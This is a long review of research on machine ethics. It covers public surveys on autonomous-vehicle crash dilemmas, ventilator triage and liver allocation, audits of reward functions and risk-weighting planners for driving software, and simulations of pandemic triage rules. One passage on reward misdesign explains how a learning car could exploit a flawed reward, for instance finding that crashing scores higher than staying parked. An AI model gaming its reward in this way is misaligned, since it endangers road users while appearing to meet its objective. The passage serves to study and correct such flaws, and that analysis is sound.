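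Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that impartiality rules out certain reasons for a choice without telling the car what to do. If a car is heading for a woman and can only save her by hitting a man, ignoring gender doesn't settle whether it should swerve. It could stay on course, choose at random, or alternate from one crash to the next. They asked 102 people about three dilemmas and offered each of these rules in turn as a third option. Participants chose the impartial option 68% of the time. They chose it most often when it meant staying on course (76%), followed by random choice (67%) and alternation (61%). Their choices depended more on the trait than on the rule. They chose impartiality 90% of the time between a man and a woman and 74% between a doctor and a homeless person, but only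 41% between a child and an elderly person, where they otherwise chose to save the child.

Bigman and Gray (2020) made the first challenge of this kind in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, which surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. When participants had to choose between saving men and women, 87.7% saved the women. When another group could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did so. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer. In another study, 89.9% of participants preferred a car whose decisions depend on the number of people and whether it would have to swerve to one whose decisions also depend on age, gender and status. Bigman and Gray added that if the website had forced people to choose between Black and white pedestrians, the results might have shown a racial bias, but nobody would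 conclude from this that the public wants racist cars.

In a reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine team objected that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. They also published answers from 585,531 visitors who had set a slider for each factor, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The answers matched most of the original results. Visitors still favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people who crossed legally. For gender and fitness, the most common setting was equal treatment, in line with the weak preferences in the original data. Social status was the exception, as people had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but put the slider in the middle when asked directly. The sliders started at the website's estimate of each visitor's preference, which may have influenced their answers, although the pattern was the same among visitors who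 moved them.

In these studies, most people do not want cars to consider gender or status. The results on age differ, and the wording of the options seems to matter. In Bigman and Gray's first study, 77% wanted the car to treat young and old equally. This fell to 61% when the option was worded as the car deciding whom to kill without considering personal features, and Paulo and colleagues got 41% with options that spelled out what the car would do. A designer who wanted to follow public opinion could find support for either considering age or ignoring it.

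### Approving of a car without wanting to ride in it

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2016) reports six online surveys about cars that might sacrifice their own passengers. In the first, 76% of the 182 participants thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians, according to the paper's 2015 version. Approval rose with the number of pedestrians saved, and was lower but did not disappear when participants imagined themselves or a relative in the car.

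Participants also wanted other people to buy cars that minimise deaths, but for themselves they preferred a car that protects its passengers regardless of the harm to others. This is a social dilemma, because each person benefits when others buy cars that minimise deaths but has a reason not to buy one. Governments often deal with such problems by making everyone follow the same rule, but participants disapproved of laws requiring cars to minimise deaths.

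The researchers also argued that a rule that saves more people in a given crash could lead to more deaths overall. They worried that people's reluctance to buy cars that follow such a rule would delay the adoption of a safer technology, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Moral Science Behind Self-Driving Cars*. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has 1,000 road deaths a year with human drivers. It would have 500 if everyone used self-driving cars that protect their passengers, and 480 if everyone used cars that minimise deaths. If 60% of drivers would switch to the protective cars but only 40% to the death-minimising ones, and deaths fall in proportion, the country would have 700 deaths with the protective cars and 792 with the death-minimising ones. A regulator who wanted to save the most lives would then choose the protective cars, even though their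 rule saves fewer people in a given crash.

This depends on what people buy, but the surveys only recorded what people said about cars they could not yet buy. It also assumes that buyers would consider how a car behaves in a very rare kind of crash.

### Choosing how close to drive

Krügel and Matthias Uhl asked Germans about small risks instead of certain deaths. Participants could move a self-driving car sideways through 99 positions between two other road users. Moving it closer to one made a collision with that road user more likely. Any collision would kill everyone involved, and the middle position minimised the overall chance of one.

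On average, people moved the car towards the vehicle with fewer people in it, and they moved it further when the numbers were more unequal. Staying in the middle would have minimised the chance of a collision, so they accepted a higher probability of a crash in return for a less deadly one. Suppose that in the middle, the chance of hitting each vehicle is 1 in a million. A shift to the right lowers the chance of hitting five people on the left to 0.7 in a million and raises the chance of hitting one person on the right to 1.5 in a million. The total chance of a collision rises from 2.0 to 2.2 in a million, but if the self-driving car is empty, expected deaths fall from 6 to 5 per million trips. The number of collisions is therefore also a proxy, and on average participants in this experiment did not choose to minimise it.

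The shifts were modest. When the self-driving car was empty, each increase of one in the ratio of passengers (from two against one to three against one, for example) moved the chosen position by a little over two of the 99 available. The result was about the same when participants imagined themselves inside the car, even though leaving the middle made their own death more likely. They seem to have understood this, because 50 of the 57 people in a follow-up group picked the middle when asked which of two positions was safest for them. Krügel and Uhl concluded that the social dilemma may be weaker when people are dealing with risks. But they asked where the car should drive, not whether participants would buy it, and in 2016 people had also approved of self-sacrifice until they were asked about buying.

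Participants also gave cyclists slightly more room than they gave a car with one occupant, although the instructions said a crash would be equally fatal for both. They may not have fully accepted that assumption, or they may have thought cyclists deserve more protection because cyclists endanger others less.

The survey began with a representative sample of 4,104 people, but only the 1,807 who answered two comprehension questions correctly took part. The results therefore describe Germans who understood a fairly abstract task, and their views may differ from those of Germans in general.

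A separate experiment in Krügel's thesis found similar trade-offs. An empty car had to endanger either five road workers or one. When the chance of an accident was 1% on either side, 90% of participants would put the single worker at risk. That share fell gradually as the researchers reduced the risk to the five. Planners that divide risk among road users by formula have to make the same kind of trade-off explicitly.

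### Who should get the ventilator

Keßler and Krumpal (2025), in *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, applied the Moral Machine's statistical method to medical triage. They recruited people in North America and Europe through an online panel in August 2023 and kept 1,998 after removing those who failed attention checks or rushed. The average participant was 35.6 years old and had 16 years of education.

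Participants imagined sitting on an ethics committee deciding which of two patients should get the only ventilator. Neither patient had any real chance of surviving without it. A computer randomly generated each patient from eight attributes. Each participant judged ten pairs and had to pick a patient in the first five. The table shows each attribute's effect on a patient's chance of being chosen, in percentage points.

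| Attribute | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival | 80% instead of 20% | +29.9 |
| | 50% instead of 20% | +18.6 |
| Age | 75 instead of 25 | −28.3 |
| | 50 instead of 25 | −11.5 |
| Children | Has children | +9.4 |
| Vaccination | Vaccinated | +7.7 |
| Volunteering | Does volunteer work | +3.8 |
| Weight | Overweight | −3 |
| Disability | Has a disability | −1 (not significant) |
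| Ventilation | Already on a ventilator | No effect |

Age counted nearly as much as the chance of survival. On these averages, a 25-year-old with a 20% chance of survival would be favoured about as much as a 75-year-old with an 80% chance, whereas a rule that maximises lives saved would choose the older patient. If the younger patient could expect another 55 years and the older one another 12, their expected life-years would be close, at 11 and 9.6. The answers therefore seem closer to maximising life-years than lives saved, though participants may have thought that the young deserve their turn. Since nobody could survive without the ventilator, the experiment can't show whether people care about the chance of survival with treatment or about how much treatment improves it.

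Participants gave no weight to whether a patient was already on a ventilator. This is surprising because philosophers and lawyers worry so much about withdrawing treatment from one patient to treat another, which is unlawful in some European countries. It may mean that the public sees no difference between giving someone a machine and taking it from someone else. But participants may not have pictured anyone switching off a machine. The computer drew the attributes independently, so in about a quarter of pairs both patients would already have been on a ventilator, although the hospital had only one available.

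Keßler and Krumpal then asked respondents to rate the fairness of eight procedures from 1 (not fair at all) to 6 (very fair). Giving priority to the best prognosis scored highest, at 5.0, followed by youngest first (4.4), sickest first (4.2), quality of life after recovery (3.8) and likely future benefit to others (3.7). Past benefit to others and first come, first served both scored 3.3, and a lottery scored lowest, at 2.4.

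People's ratings mostly matched their choices. For example, an 80% chance of survival counted for 31.6 points more among those who considered the prognosis rule fair than among those who did not. But many people endorsed both prioritising the sickest patients and prioritising those with the best prognosis, which conflict because the sickest patients often have the worst prognosis. Participants also rated the quality-of-life rule as moderately fair but gave almost no weight to disability in their choices. Keßler and Krumpal take this as evidence of a norm against discrimination. Participants may also have been unable to judge a patient's future quality of life from "has a disability", or have been reluctant to be seen choosing against disabled people.

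In the last five pairs, participants could leave the choice to chance. They did so in only 20.3% of pairs, but 61.6% of participants did so at least once. Perhaps they dislike lotteries as a general policy but accept them when two patients seem equally deserving. Matros and colleagues, by contrast, found support for equal chances in car crashes, and it's unclear whether the difference comes from the setting or the questions.

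### Allocating livers

Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023), in *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, surveyed 172 British adults. Of these, 69.2% found it acceptable to use AI to allocate livers, compared with 84.3% for AI in medicine generally, and 87.2% wanted a transplant committee to be able to override it. Most expected AI to be more consistent and less biased than people, but worse at considering the details of a case. About a tenth said they would be less likely to donate their organs. If they meant it, the loss of donated organs could cause more deaths than a better ranking of patients would prevent.

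Participants divided 100 points among five qualities in a decision-maker. They gave the most to accuracy, while the ability to explain a decision came fourth, ahead of only empathy. But someone must still decide what an accurate system should predict, and the survey only partly answers that. Majorities thought urgency, likelihood of survival, life-years gained, youth, quality of life, drinking, and whether the patient would take their medication should all affect priority. They considered gender, crime, social disadvantage and future contribution to society irrelevant. Their views were much the same whether a committee or an AI would make the decision.

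This leaves open which patient to prioritise when one is more urgent and the other would gain more life-years, which is when a ranking matters most. Participants were also divided on how an AI should learn what to prioritise. 40.7% wanted it to learn from past human decisions, which could reproduce old biases, while 34.9% wanted people to program its objectives explicitly.

### Language models and the same dilemmas

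Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave Moral Machine dilemmas to 75 versions of chatbot language models. He calculated how the nine factors affected each model's choices and measured how far these effects were from the human averages. A tenfold increase in model size reduced the distance by about 21%, though size accounted for only half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to the human averages, especially the smaller ones.

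A model closer to the human averages is not obviously better. The averages include a preference for people of high social status, which visitors to the website rejected when they set the sliders. A model without this bias would be closer to what people said they wanted, but further from the averages on that factor, so it would score worse when distance from the averages is used as a proxy for good judgement.

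### Whether a majority can justify a rule

Some researchers want to turn survey answers directly into an objective. *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* derives weights for scoring a car's behaviour from the choices of 89 people, who cared most about physical and psychological harm. The main argument for this approach is that the public bears the risks. Krügel thinks citizens should have a say in how cars distribute risk because they use the roads. He and Uhl suggest that training software on the judgements of a representative sample could build consensus, which might make it acceptable to impose risks on people. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues similarly argue that public support, if larger studies confirm it, would give AI in liver allocation democratic legitimacy. Another, more practical argument is that people who reject a car's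 rules may refuse to use it.

Critics reply that a survey counts preferences without examining the reasons for them. Krügel's thesis lists several such objections, including that the preferences may be racist and that most respondents have little experience of self-driving cars. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the Moral Machine's approach as a partial move away from philosophical ethics. One compromise, which *Goodness behind a wheel* calls a "hybrid" methodology, combines the public's intuitions with expert judgement. Awad and colleagues did not want public opinion to decide everything either, but they thought policymakers should at least know when they are going against it.

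A policy can also win majority approval despite strong disagreement. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses the Moral Machine data and treats each country as a voter that approves a policy if it agrees with the policy on more than half of the dilemmas it has a strong opinion on. A country could therefore approve a policy that it strongly disagrees with on almost half of those dilemmas. The country's opinion is an average, so some of its citizens may disagree with the policy on nearly all of them.

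If a rule that favours the young denies a 75-year-old a ventilator, that person could complain that a group with an average age of 35.6 had voted for people like themselves. One answer is that age, unlike race, changes over a lifetime, so such a rule can improve everyone's chance of growing old. This is a serious argument, but its strength doesn't depend on how many people accept it, and it offers little to people who are already old when the rule begins. Votes seem better suited to questions where nobody has a strong complaint against any of the options, such as whether a car that must hit one of two strangers should stay on course or choose at random.

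## Formal and simulation studies of how driving software weighs harm

Surveys can show how people want a car to treat cyclists, but someone must then write the answer as a formula. Researchers can calculate how that formula scores a crash or a cancelled trip, and run it in simulated traffic to see who ends up at risk. This work has uncovered trade-offs that hardly anyone would defend if asked.

### Checks on published reward functions

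In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error, and a reward function gives it points for each step. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues developed eight checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 papers. The papers date from 2017 to 2020, so the results describe early research code, not the robotaxis now on the road. The researchers reconstructed the reward function in detail for ten of the papers, mostly with help from its designers.

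| Check | Sign of a problem | Papers with the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping | Points for a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 |
| Preference order | A plainly worse trip scores higher | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | Driving beats staying put even at a very high crash rate | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | The software learns bad behaviour that earns points | No catastrophic cases, one mild one |
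| Missing outcomes | The function ignores something that matters | No count |
| Double counting | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | Designers adjusted the points until the car drove well | 8 of 8 whose authors described their method |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the set-up | 9 of 10 |

A function that fails any of the first four checks is faulty, while failing one of the last four is only a warning sign. Designers use shaping, which gives extra points for behaviour along the way, because a learner that gets points only on arrival may take a very long time to learn anything. But the extra points can discourage good driving. One function penalised every lane change, even one that would give an erratic pedestrian more room. In a racing game, another team rewarded its car for staying near the middle of the track, and the car stayed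 there even when this was not the best line.

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten functions, and seven of those gave the crash more points. In one of the seven, by Jianyu Chen and colleagues, a car travelling at 5 metres a second earned about 5 points every tenth of a second and lost 10 points for a collision. Two tenths of a second of driving therefore offset a crash, while a parked car received only small penalties for delay.

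The third check asks how often a car could crash before the function would favour leaving it parked. Let *G* be the total reward for a trip and *p* the probability that the trip succeeds. The *indifference point* is the value of *p* at which driving and staying put score the same:

*p* · *G*(success) + (1 − *p*) · *G*(crash) = *G*(staying put)

In the paper's worked example, a successful trip earns 10 points, a crash halfway earns −10 and staying put earns −5. Driving and staying put have the same expected reward when *p*, the probability of a successful trip, is 0.25, or one successful trip for every three crashes. On a 1 km route, the car would then drive an average of 0.83 km per crash: half a kilometre on the failed trip and a third of a kilometre on successful ones. Driving therefore scores at least as well as staying put as long as the car crashes no more than once per 0.83 km.

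Increasing the crash penalty helps less than one might expect. If the penalty in this example were 1,000 points, one crash every 67 km would still be acceptable under the function. Requiring 100,000 km between crashes would take a penalty of about 1.5 million points, compared with a reward of 10 points for arriving.

None of the nine functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as such a driver would have been acceptable. The comparison is rough, because Knox and colleagues calculated the benchmark by multiplying the crash rate of sober teenagers by an estimate of the effect of alcohol, and one of the nine functions was for the racing game. But these limitations could hardly account for a factor of 2,000.

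Designers can defend a low crash penalty by arguing that a learner penalised heavily for every crash will discover that the safest policy is not to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and suggest starting with software that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually as the car improves. Otherwise the penalty stays low even after the car has learned to drive. Trial and error can also hide a penalty that is too low. If a designer adjusts the reward values until one learner drives acceptably, a better learner trained with the same values may still discover that crashing earns a higher score.

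A 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues found that most reward functions for driving software still combined their goals by adding them up. None of the reviewed functions strictly enforced a speed limit, though some penalised speeding in proportion to the excess. Apart from the eight manual checks, the reviewers found no comprehensive method for validating a reward function.

A more recent example is the reward in Li and Okhrin (2025), *Learning to Drive Ethically*, which gives 25 points for arriving and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for leaving the road or hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. A stationary car earns nothing, so on these numbers alone, a car that arrived three times and hit five pedestrians would score the same as one that never moved. The reward also gives points for speed and progress, which further favours driving over staying still. However, Li and Okhrin added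 a separate limit on risk rather than relying on this reward to prevent harm.

### Weights, constraints and priority orders

An engineer can make a planner more cautious by including harm as a weighted term in its objective, setting a hard limit on harm, or ranking harm above other goals.

A planner that gives harm a numerical weight can trade it against other goals, such as saving time. Suppose a planner loses 1 point for each second of delay and 1,000 points for each serious injury it expects to cause. A manoeuvre that saves one second and adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of a serious injury gains 1 point and loses 0.1, so the planner carries it out. At these weights, one serious injury counts the same as 1,000 seconds of delay, or just under 17 minutes. Raising the injury weight to a million points raises the equivalent delay to about eleven and a half days, but the planner will still accept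 added risk to save time when the risk is small enough.

Putting a price on harm is not a fault in itself, since every car journey exposes somebody to a little danger for the sake of arriving. Governments set such prices openly. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing all of a car's goals in money so that nobody has to invent weights. This would make the price easier to criticise, but a cyclist could still object that she bears the risk while the passengers save the time.

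A hard constraint limits risk instead of weighing harm against other goals. The limit can't be zero, because driving always carries some risk and the car would never set off. Below the limit, the constraint has no effect, so the software needs another criterion to choose between a barely acceptable path and a much safer one.

Hard constraints also provide no way to choose when every option breaks one. Wu and Lyu (2026), in *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement*, describe a car in a narrow, partly blocked street with an ambulance approaching. The car must make way for the ambulance, stay on its side of a double yellow line and keep a minimum distance from everything around it. If no path does all three, the software typically stops the car, which obstructs the ambulance. Wu and Lyu cite news reports of robotaxis blocking ambulances in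 San Francisco and Austin.

Ranking rules by priority always yields an answer, because some path does at least as well as the others on the top rule. But precise measurements rarely tie, so the lower rules seldom matter. If safety comes first, a path with a collision probability of 10 in a million ranks above one with 11 in a million, even if it takes an hour longer, and staying parked ranks above both. Designers therefore add thresholds. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a system that ranks four goals, including safety and comfort, and gives each a threshold that somebody has to tune by hand. Once a path meets the safety threshold, extra safety doesn't affect its ranking, as with a constraint.

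Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed a more flexible version, the *rulebook*, in 2019. A rulebook is a set of rules ordered by priority, but it need not rank every rule against every other, so two rules can have equal standing. The planner measures how badly each path breaks each rule and looks for the path that breaks the important ones least. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend rulebooks because they need no weights and because designers can learn part of the ranking from data.

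The ranking can still produce odd results. A car that ranks "do not cross the centre line" above "make progress" will wait indefinitely behind a parked van, while one with the reverse order will cross the line even to save a second. Most drivers would wait a while and then go round, and weights handle this kind of trade-off well. There is therefore a good case for using weights among minor goals and something stricter for serious harm.

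### Relaxing rules that conflict

Wu and Lyu's method applies when every path would break a rule. It divides the rules into negotiable and non-negotiable ones and measures how far a path breaks each one. In the first stage, the software keeps the non-negotiable rules and finds the smallest total breach of the others that leaves the car at least one path. In the second, it allows a slightly larger breach and compares the available paths by the risk to each person nearby. It discards a path if another poses less risk to someone and no more risk to anyone else. From the remaining paths, it chooses the one closest to what the car would normally have done.

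One of the two simulated scenes shows why the second stage is useful: minimising rule-breaking can be a poor proxy for safety. The car is waiting at a red light, with stationary vehicles ahead, when an out-of-control vehicle approaches from behind. Edging into the emergency lane would be the smallest breach of the rules, but it would leave the car close to the likely point of impact. Under the two-stage method, the car accelerates and moves further into the lane, which is a more serious breach but lowers the risk of a crash.

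The first stage also brings back trade-offs by adding up breaches of different rules. Coming a metre too close to a pedestrian counts the same as going a metre into a forbidden lane, unless someone rescales the breaches. The choice of non-negotiable rules matters even more. In both scenes, the only such rule is that the car must stay within the drivable area, so keeping a safe distance from a pedestrian or cyclist is negotiable. The second stage partly makes up for this by giving people without a vehicle around them a higher risk for the same impact. Wu and Lyu report no success rates, so the scenes illustrate the method without showing how often it works.

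### Choosing between two paths

A planner needs a rule for dividing harm among people, as well as for how much harm to accept. Suppose a car can take one of two paths past a cyclist. The figures for the expected harm to each person or group are invented.

| | Cyclist | Another car | Passengers | Total | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Path 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 | 4 |

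A planner that minimises total risk takes path 1. A planner that protects whoever is worst off takes path 2, where the highest individual risk is 4 instead of 8. A planner that caps each person's risk at 6 also takes path 2, because path 1 exceeds the cap.

The last two rules agree here but often would not. If the choice were between a path with risks of 5, 1 and 1 and a path with risks of 4, 4 and 4, both would satisfy the cap, and a planner that then minimised the total would choose the first. A planner that protected the worst-off would choose the second, which lowers the cyclist's risk by one unit but raises the total from 7 to 12. A cap protects people from extreme risks without requiring everyone else to accept much more risk for small improvements, but someone has to justify the level at which it is set.

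Another option is to penalise inequality. The average difference between two people's risks is 4.67 on path 1 and 0.67 on path 2. If a planner adds this difference to the average risk, even a weight of one-tenth is enough to make it choose path 2. With a very large weight, the planner would choose risks of 9, 9 and 9 over 4, 4 and 3 because they are perfectly equal, although everyone would be worse off. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality.

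### A planner with five principles

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built the first full planner to combine such rules, drawing on recommendations by an EU expert group. The planner scores each candidate path by the risk (expected harm) to every road user, with harm rated from 0 to 1. A neural network forecasts where other people will go, and the planner uses these forecasts to get the collision probabilities.

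The harm estimate comes from US crash records and depends mainly on how abruptly a person's speed changes. In a collision at a closing speed of 32 km/h between a 1,500 kg car and a cyclist who weighs 100 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by 30 km/h and the car's by only 2 km/h. The model has separate settings for people inside and outside vehicles. It leaves out age and sex and, by design, does not rank death against lifelong disability. The planner therefore minimises the risk of serious injury, without counting deaths separately.

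Its five principles are:

- **Lowest overall risk:** the planner averages the risk over all road users.
- **Equal treatment:** it penalises differences between their risks.
- **Priority for the worst-off:** it penalises the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely.
- **Responsibility:** it gives less weight to the risk of people who are responsible for the danger.
- **Maximum acceptable risk:** it rejects paths that go over a cap if any other path is available.

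The worst-off principle differs from the one in the two-path example because it depends on the size of the harm but not on its probability. Used alone, it could make a car swerve towards several likely minor collisions to avoid a nearly impossible fatal one. The planner softens it with an adjustable exponent and adds it to the other principles.

The first four principles have weights, so the planner can trade each one against the others and against comfort and speed. The cap is a constraint with a fallback. If every path exceeds it, the planner drops comfort and speed from the score and compares the paths by risk alone. The design uses all three of the engineer's tools and avoids the paralysis that Wu and Lyu describe.

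Responsibility is the most contentious of the five. A road user can become responsible by breaking a traffic rule, driving a heavy vehicle, or having had more room to avoid the crash. The first of these resembles the Moral Machine visitors' preference for pedestrians who cross legally. Geisslinger and colleagues hope that discounting for responsibility will discourage people who know that self-driving cars will stop from stepping in front of them. But they admit that software cannot easily distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger, and they never let the discount reach 100%.

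They ran the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others written to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Most risks were close to zero, so they looked at the 100 highest for each group. Both planners that considered risk lowered it for everyone compared with the standard one. The ethical planner exposed the car to about the same risk as the selfish planner did, but exposed other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to considerably less. Pedestrians and cyclists still bore more risk than the car because a crash hurts them more.

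This comparison favours the ethical planner because it uses the same risk estimates that the planner was minimising. The harm from crashes that occurred in the simulator is a more independent test, and by that measure the ethical and selfish planners did about the same total harm to other road users. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. That explanation is plausible, but it leaves the benefit to other people uncertain.

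The tests also left out responsibility, since the simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not respond to the car. The paper sets all the weights equal as an example and does not propose a value for the cap. The planner can apply these numbers once they are chosen, but Geisslinger and colleagues want society to settle them, and it has not yet done so.

### Risk from other people's point of view

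Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, argue that this planner still assesses risk only from the car's point of view. The same encounter can pose different risks to each party, partly because a crash may injure one more than the other and partly because they have different information. If a self-driving car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in, its sensors may show plenty of room, but the other driver has had no warning. Tolksdorf and colleagues also mention a published comment objecting that the principles of Geisslinger's planner can conflict. The first two principles do conflict in the two-path example, though a planner with several aims could hardly avoid that.

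The researchers' own planner estimates how uncertain other people are about what the car will do next. Its settings minimise the car's risk (egoistic), everyone else's risk (altruistic) or both together (collective). They tested these settings in 683 simulated scenarios at T-junctions, merges and a US highway. The car took on 7.5% to 8.7% more risk with the collective setting than with the egoistic one, while the risk to each of the other road users fell by 8.4% to 22.3%, depending on how uncertain the others were.

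The altruistic setting did worst overall. It put the car at much greater risk without consistently making others much safer than the collective setting did. Concern for others barely slowed the car, which covered an average of 52.3 metres at the T-junctions with the egoistic setting and about 52 with the collective one. When merging, it went slightly further with the collective setting if other drivers could easily predict its movements, because it could use narrower gaps without surprising them. If they could not, it slowed down and waited for a bigger gap.

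The improvement comes from measuring risk more fully. The collective score is still a total, so the rule for dividing risk has not changed. A planner using this score would take path 1 past the cyclist if the estimates were 8, 1 and 1.

The researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand at low, moderate or high, because methods for estimating it are at an early stage. As in the earlier tests, the other road users did not react. At a real junction, an oncoming driver might brake for a car that turns early, which would make the egoistic setting look safer than it did here. The driver might also hesitate when the car waits, which could create new risks. The percentages are therefore better evidence that the point of view matters than of how much injury it would prevent.

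### Learning to drive under a limit on risk

Geisslinger's planner recalculates everything at each step, but a learning system can use the same principles during training. Using 1,300 traffic scenes from Waymo's public recordings, Li and Okhrin trained software to maximise reward while keeping a separate *cost* below a limit. The ethical cost combined average risk, inequality and worst possible harm, as in Geisslinger's planner, while the selfish cost counted only risk to the car.

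The training method enforces this constraint by adjusting a penalty weight until the limit holds. The weight rises while the average cost is above the limit and can fall once it is below. Because the limit applies to the average over many trips, it does not cap the risk to any particular cyclist, and the software can meet it despite a dangerous trip if enough safe trips offset that one.

Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so the cost was nearly always close to zero and gave the software little to learn from. Li and Okhrin therefore made it revisit the informative moments more often, then tested several versions on 75 new scenes. The table shows each version's average risks. The tightest limit applied to all but the first two versions.

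| Version | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Ethical cost as a penalty in the reward | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Ethical cost with a limit, without the extra practice | 0.165 | 0.049 |
| Selfish cost with a limit, full method | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Ethical cost with a limit, full method | 0.071 | 0.029 |

The full ethical version cut the risk to others by 82% compared with the reward-only version. In one scene, it stayed behind a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic, while the reward-only version tried to squeeze past. Without the extra practice, however, the constraint did no better than an ordinary penalty, because the software never learned to keep within the limit. Adding a constraint to the training problem therefore does not guarantee that the trained car will respect it.

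Li and Okhrin conclude that considering others also protects the car's passengers. This seems to contradict Tolksdorf and colleagues, whose car had to accept more risk to help others. The difference may come from the training goal. Li and Okhrin's selfish version was trained only to keep its own risk below a limit, whereas Tolksdorf and colleagues' egoistic planner minimised its own risk. The pattern also did not hold under the loosest limit, where the selfish version had the lower risk to the car, at 0.025 against 0.031. With only 75 scenes and widely varying results, differences of this size may be chance, but the fall from 0.398 to 0.071 is much harder to attribute to chance.

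The simulation also made the task easier than real driving. The software received accurate positions for everyone nearby, and the risk calculation used the paths that pedestrians and cyclists later took, with some random error added. A real car has to detect people and predict their paths, and those whose movements are hardest to predict may most need protection.

### Learning the objective from human judgements

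Researchers can also derive the objective from people's judgements, which would spare designers from choosing the weights. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried this in *The Ethical Decision Head*, using 200 written scenarios in which a car cannot avoid a collision and must stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Two college students with no training in ethics judged which outcome in each pair was more ethical. A model learned to predict their preferences, and its predictions became the largest part of the reward for a second model that chose the car's action.

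The researchers had also labelled the choice in each scenario that would cause the fewest pedestrian casualties. The trained model's choice matched this label in 42.5% of the test scenarios. When they removed the human judgements and trained on a hand-written reward, the match rate peaked at 90.3%. They concluded that the students had rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over minimising casualties, and that the model had faithfully learned this preference.

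The model's low agreement with the labels looks more like a training fault than a preference for self-sacrifice or inaction. Swerving left was the labelled choice in half of the scenarios, so always swerving left would have matched about half of the labels. The model never swerved left, though it did swerve right, and a preference for self-sacrifice or inaction gives no obvious reason to treat the two directions differently. The paper's plots also show the learned reward drifting away from the intended one. The result does fit the surveys in which people wanted a car to consider more than the number of lives saved, and on that reading low agreement with the labels would not be a failure.

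Two raters are also too few to represent other people. The labels are a proxy too, since they count only pedestrians, although the paper describes the aim as minimising total casualties. Still, the experiment shows that human judgements can introduce an unwritten objective, which a designer may notice only by comparing the model's choices with an explicit standard.

### A supervisor that checks for objections

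Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, leave the planner's objective largely unchanged and add a layer that monitors the paths it produces. Their example is a car stuck behind a cyclist on a two-way road. The layer keeps a score between 0 and 1 for each of three parties. The policymaker's score falls when the car crosses the centre line, the cyclist's falls when the car comes too close or follows closely for too long, and the driver's falls as the delay grows. If any score drops below its threshold, the car plans a new path. In simulation, the layer triggered replanning when a path no longer suited one of the parties.

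The design records whose objection caused a change, which a single weighted total would hide. It also protects each party separately, so a large benefit to the driver cannot make up for a very low score for the cyclist. But the thresholds are constraints, and there may be no path that satisfies all three.

The scores themselves also trade delay against danger. Once a limit is passed, the policymaker's and driver's scores both shrink by about 18% for each further unit, whether that unit is a metre over the centre line or a second of waiting. If both thresholds were, hypothetically, 0.5, the driver's score would trigger a new plan three and a half seconds after the tolerated wait had ended, while the policymaker's score would not do so until the car was three and a half metres over the line, about the width of a lane. Suryana and colleagues say that designers can adjust these rates, but anyone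 who does so is again deciding how much danger to accept to reduce delay.

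## Simulations of pandemic triage rules on patient records

Engineers can test a driving planner in simulated traffic, and the nearest equivalent for a triage rule is to apply it to old hospital records. More than 30 US states wrote crisis standards of care during the COVID-19 pandemic, but hospitals rarely had to ration ventilators under them. Researchers have since applied these rules to the records of patients who received ventilators. The records show who lived, so researchers can count how many survivors each rule would have denied a ventilator.

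### From a SOFA score to a priority band

The SOFA score gives each of six organ systems between 0 points (working normally) and 4 (failing), for a total of 0 to 24. Jezmir, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of Crisis Standards of Care Guidelines*, report that nearly 90% of the states with a triage formula used this score or a modified version of it. New York's guideline, from 2015, is one of the simplest. Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline*, programmed it in four steps:

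1. Exclude patients who will almost certainly die even with treatment, such as those with a brain injury who do not move in response to pain.
2. Put everyone else in a colour band: red for a SOFA score up to 7, yellow for 8 to 11 and blue for 12 or more. (The original guideline had no band for a score of exactly 7.)
3. Let patients who are partway through a trial period keep their ventilators. Give the remaining machines to red patients, then yellow, then blue, and draw lots when a band has more patients than machines.
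4. Score each patient again after two days, after five days and every two days from then on. A patient whose score has worsened drops to blue and may lose the ventilator.

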